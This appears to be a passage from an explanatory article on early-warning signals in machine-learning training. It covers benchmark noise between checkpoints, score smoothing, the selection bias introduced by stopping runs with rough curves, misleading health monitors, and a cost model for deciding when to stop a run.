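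Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, followed ten beehives, five of which collapsed. Variance and correlation often rose before a collapse, as theory predicts, but they also rose in hives that survived. The signals' ROC-AUC ranged from 0.32 to 0.66, and the best signal was the average temperature. A signal can therefore behave as theory predicts and still be useless for deciding which hive to treat. Validation loss is a similarly simple measurement, and a more elaborate signal ought to predict generalisation failure better than it does.

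### Ordinary noise between checkpoints

Benchmark scores go up and down even when nothing is wrong, so an alarm based on accuracy needs an estimate of the normal variation. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found that the accuracy of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points in the last 30 checkpoints of training. They define a benchmark's noise as

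noise = standard deviation of the last n checkpoint scores ÷ their average

For scores of 50, 51, 49, 52 and 48, the standard deviation is 1.6 and the noise is 3.2%, so a sixth score of 48 would be no reason to worry.

This estimate needs only one run. To see whether it reflects other kinds of noise, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models, ten that differed only in their initial weights and ten that differed only in the order of their data. Benchmarks with noisy final checkpoints also varied more between these models. The R² with final-checkpoint noise was 0.82 for initial weights, 0.86 for data order, and 0.95 for the variation between checkpoints over a whole run. A developer can therefore identify noisy benchmarks without repeating the run. But the correlation does not mean the different kinds of noise are equally large, and scores may vary more in the middle of a run, when the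 learning rate is higher.

Noise also raises total variation. If a model's true accuracy is constant and its scores are independent and normally distributed around it, the average size of the change from one checkpoint to the next is about 1.13 times the standard deviation. For the multiple-choice questions on which Nishida and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 2.9 points, noise alone would give a total variation of about 3.3 points. An alarm set below that level would go off constantly.

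Measuring how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting right answers, can reduce the noise. Heineman and colleagues calculated a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the spread of scores between different models with the noise within one model. Using probabilities raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K's mathematics problems and from 2.0 to 41.8 on a set of programming tasks. Changes that remain after this switch, like the swings that Wen and colleagues saw in OLMo3, are less likely to be noise.

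Another option is to smooth the scores. Heineman and colleagues compared partly trained models and found that a moving average of the scores predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint did at almost every point in training. But smoothing delays the warning. If the average moves a fifth of the way towards each new score, it takes about three checkpoints to reflect half of a sudden fall.

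### What happens when developers keep selecting for smooth training?

Systematic false alarms do more damage than random ones. Both waste some good runs, but systematic ones also favour the same kinds of model every time.

Runs that learn slowly are the most obvious ones to be stopped by mistake. Automatic tuning tools already stop runs that fall behind. Naik and colleagues describe one such rule, from Google's Vizier service, which ends a run if it is doing worse than the median earlier run had done at the same point. Zhao and colleagues tested how well an early lead predicts the final order, using pairs of runs that differed in a code change. The change took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the training curves could not reflect it before then. The run that was ahead at that point finished ahead in 46% of the 36 pairs, about as often as expected by chance. Two large language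 models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, put all 36 pairs in the right order when given a description of the change.

No threshold on early accuracy can prevent false warnings for grokking runs, which are the extreme case, but a developer who knows that a method learns slowly can exempt it from the rule.

A preference for smooth curves can also remove the best models. Suppose 20 of 100 runs are excellent and the rest are ordinary. Half of the excellent runs have rough training curves, perhaps because they use high learning rates, and so do a tenth of the ordinary ones. Stopping every rough run leaves 10 excellent models and 72 ordinary ones, so the share of excellent models falls from 20% to 12%. If the developer bases the next experiments on the remaining runs, the loss compounds. Selecting for smooth curves would also keep models that have settled firmly on the wrong rule.

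Some monitors can score damaged models above healthy ones. RankMe estimates how many directions a model's internal representations use, and developers usually take a fall as a sign of damage. In the model that Wang made memorise eight examples, a version of RankMe rose to 878, compared with 813 in the healthy model. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest value would have kept one of the worst. Recalibrating the alarm would not help, because a different kind of damage, caused by too high a learning rate, lowered the same measure.

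Finally, a monitor can lose its value when developers train against it. With gradient clipping, for example, if the software caps the gradient norm at 1 and records it only afterwards, the record will never show a value above 1, however unstable the run becomes. Penalising a warning sign can improve generalisation, as Johnson and Zhang's penalty on disagreement between two networks lowered test error. But two networks can also reduce their disagreement by learning the same shortcut, so low disagreement is weaker evidence of good generalisation after training with this penalty.

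The same thing can happen without any penalty if a team keeps changing its settings until the alarms stop, because some of the changes will hide the symptom without fixing the cause. Developers can guard against this by keeping at least one test that they never use for training or tuning, just as they keep a test set apart from a validation set.

### What does a missed failure cost?

Overlooking signs of failure can also waste machine time. An early training run with *Numbat* (2026), a machine-learning software stack, stayed at about a fifth of its target score for 43 epochs, or 1.5 days of machine time, before anybody noticed. Several small differences from the reference software had combined to stop the network learning properly. Nothing crashed and the loss kept falling, so an alarm for loss spikes would not have gone off. The developers then added an automatic check that compares the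 validation score after each epoch with the score of a trusted run at the same point. The check requires a trusted run, but it can detect a failure even when training looks stable.

In a case like this, the missed failure costs only the wasted computing. It costs far more if somebody uses the failed model. If that would do harm worth H, the stopping rule becomes

(1 − p) × V − p × H < C

With V at 300 and C at 90, stopping is right when p is above 70% if a failed model does no harm (H = 0). This threshold falls to 35% if H is 300. If H is 3,000, as it might be for a medical system, the threshold is about 6%, so a warning could justify stopping even if it is usually wrong.

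However, a thorough test before release removes most of H, whether or not there was a warning during training. H stays large mainly when nobody has the right test, as with the pneumonia detector that relied on a metal token. The absence of a warning is also least reassuring for these failures, since a network that has learned a shortcut can train very smoothly.
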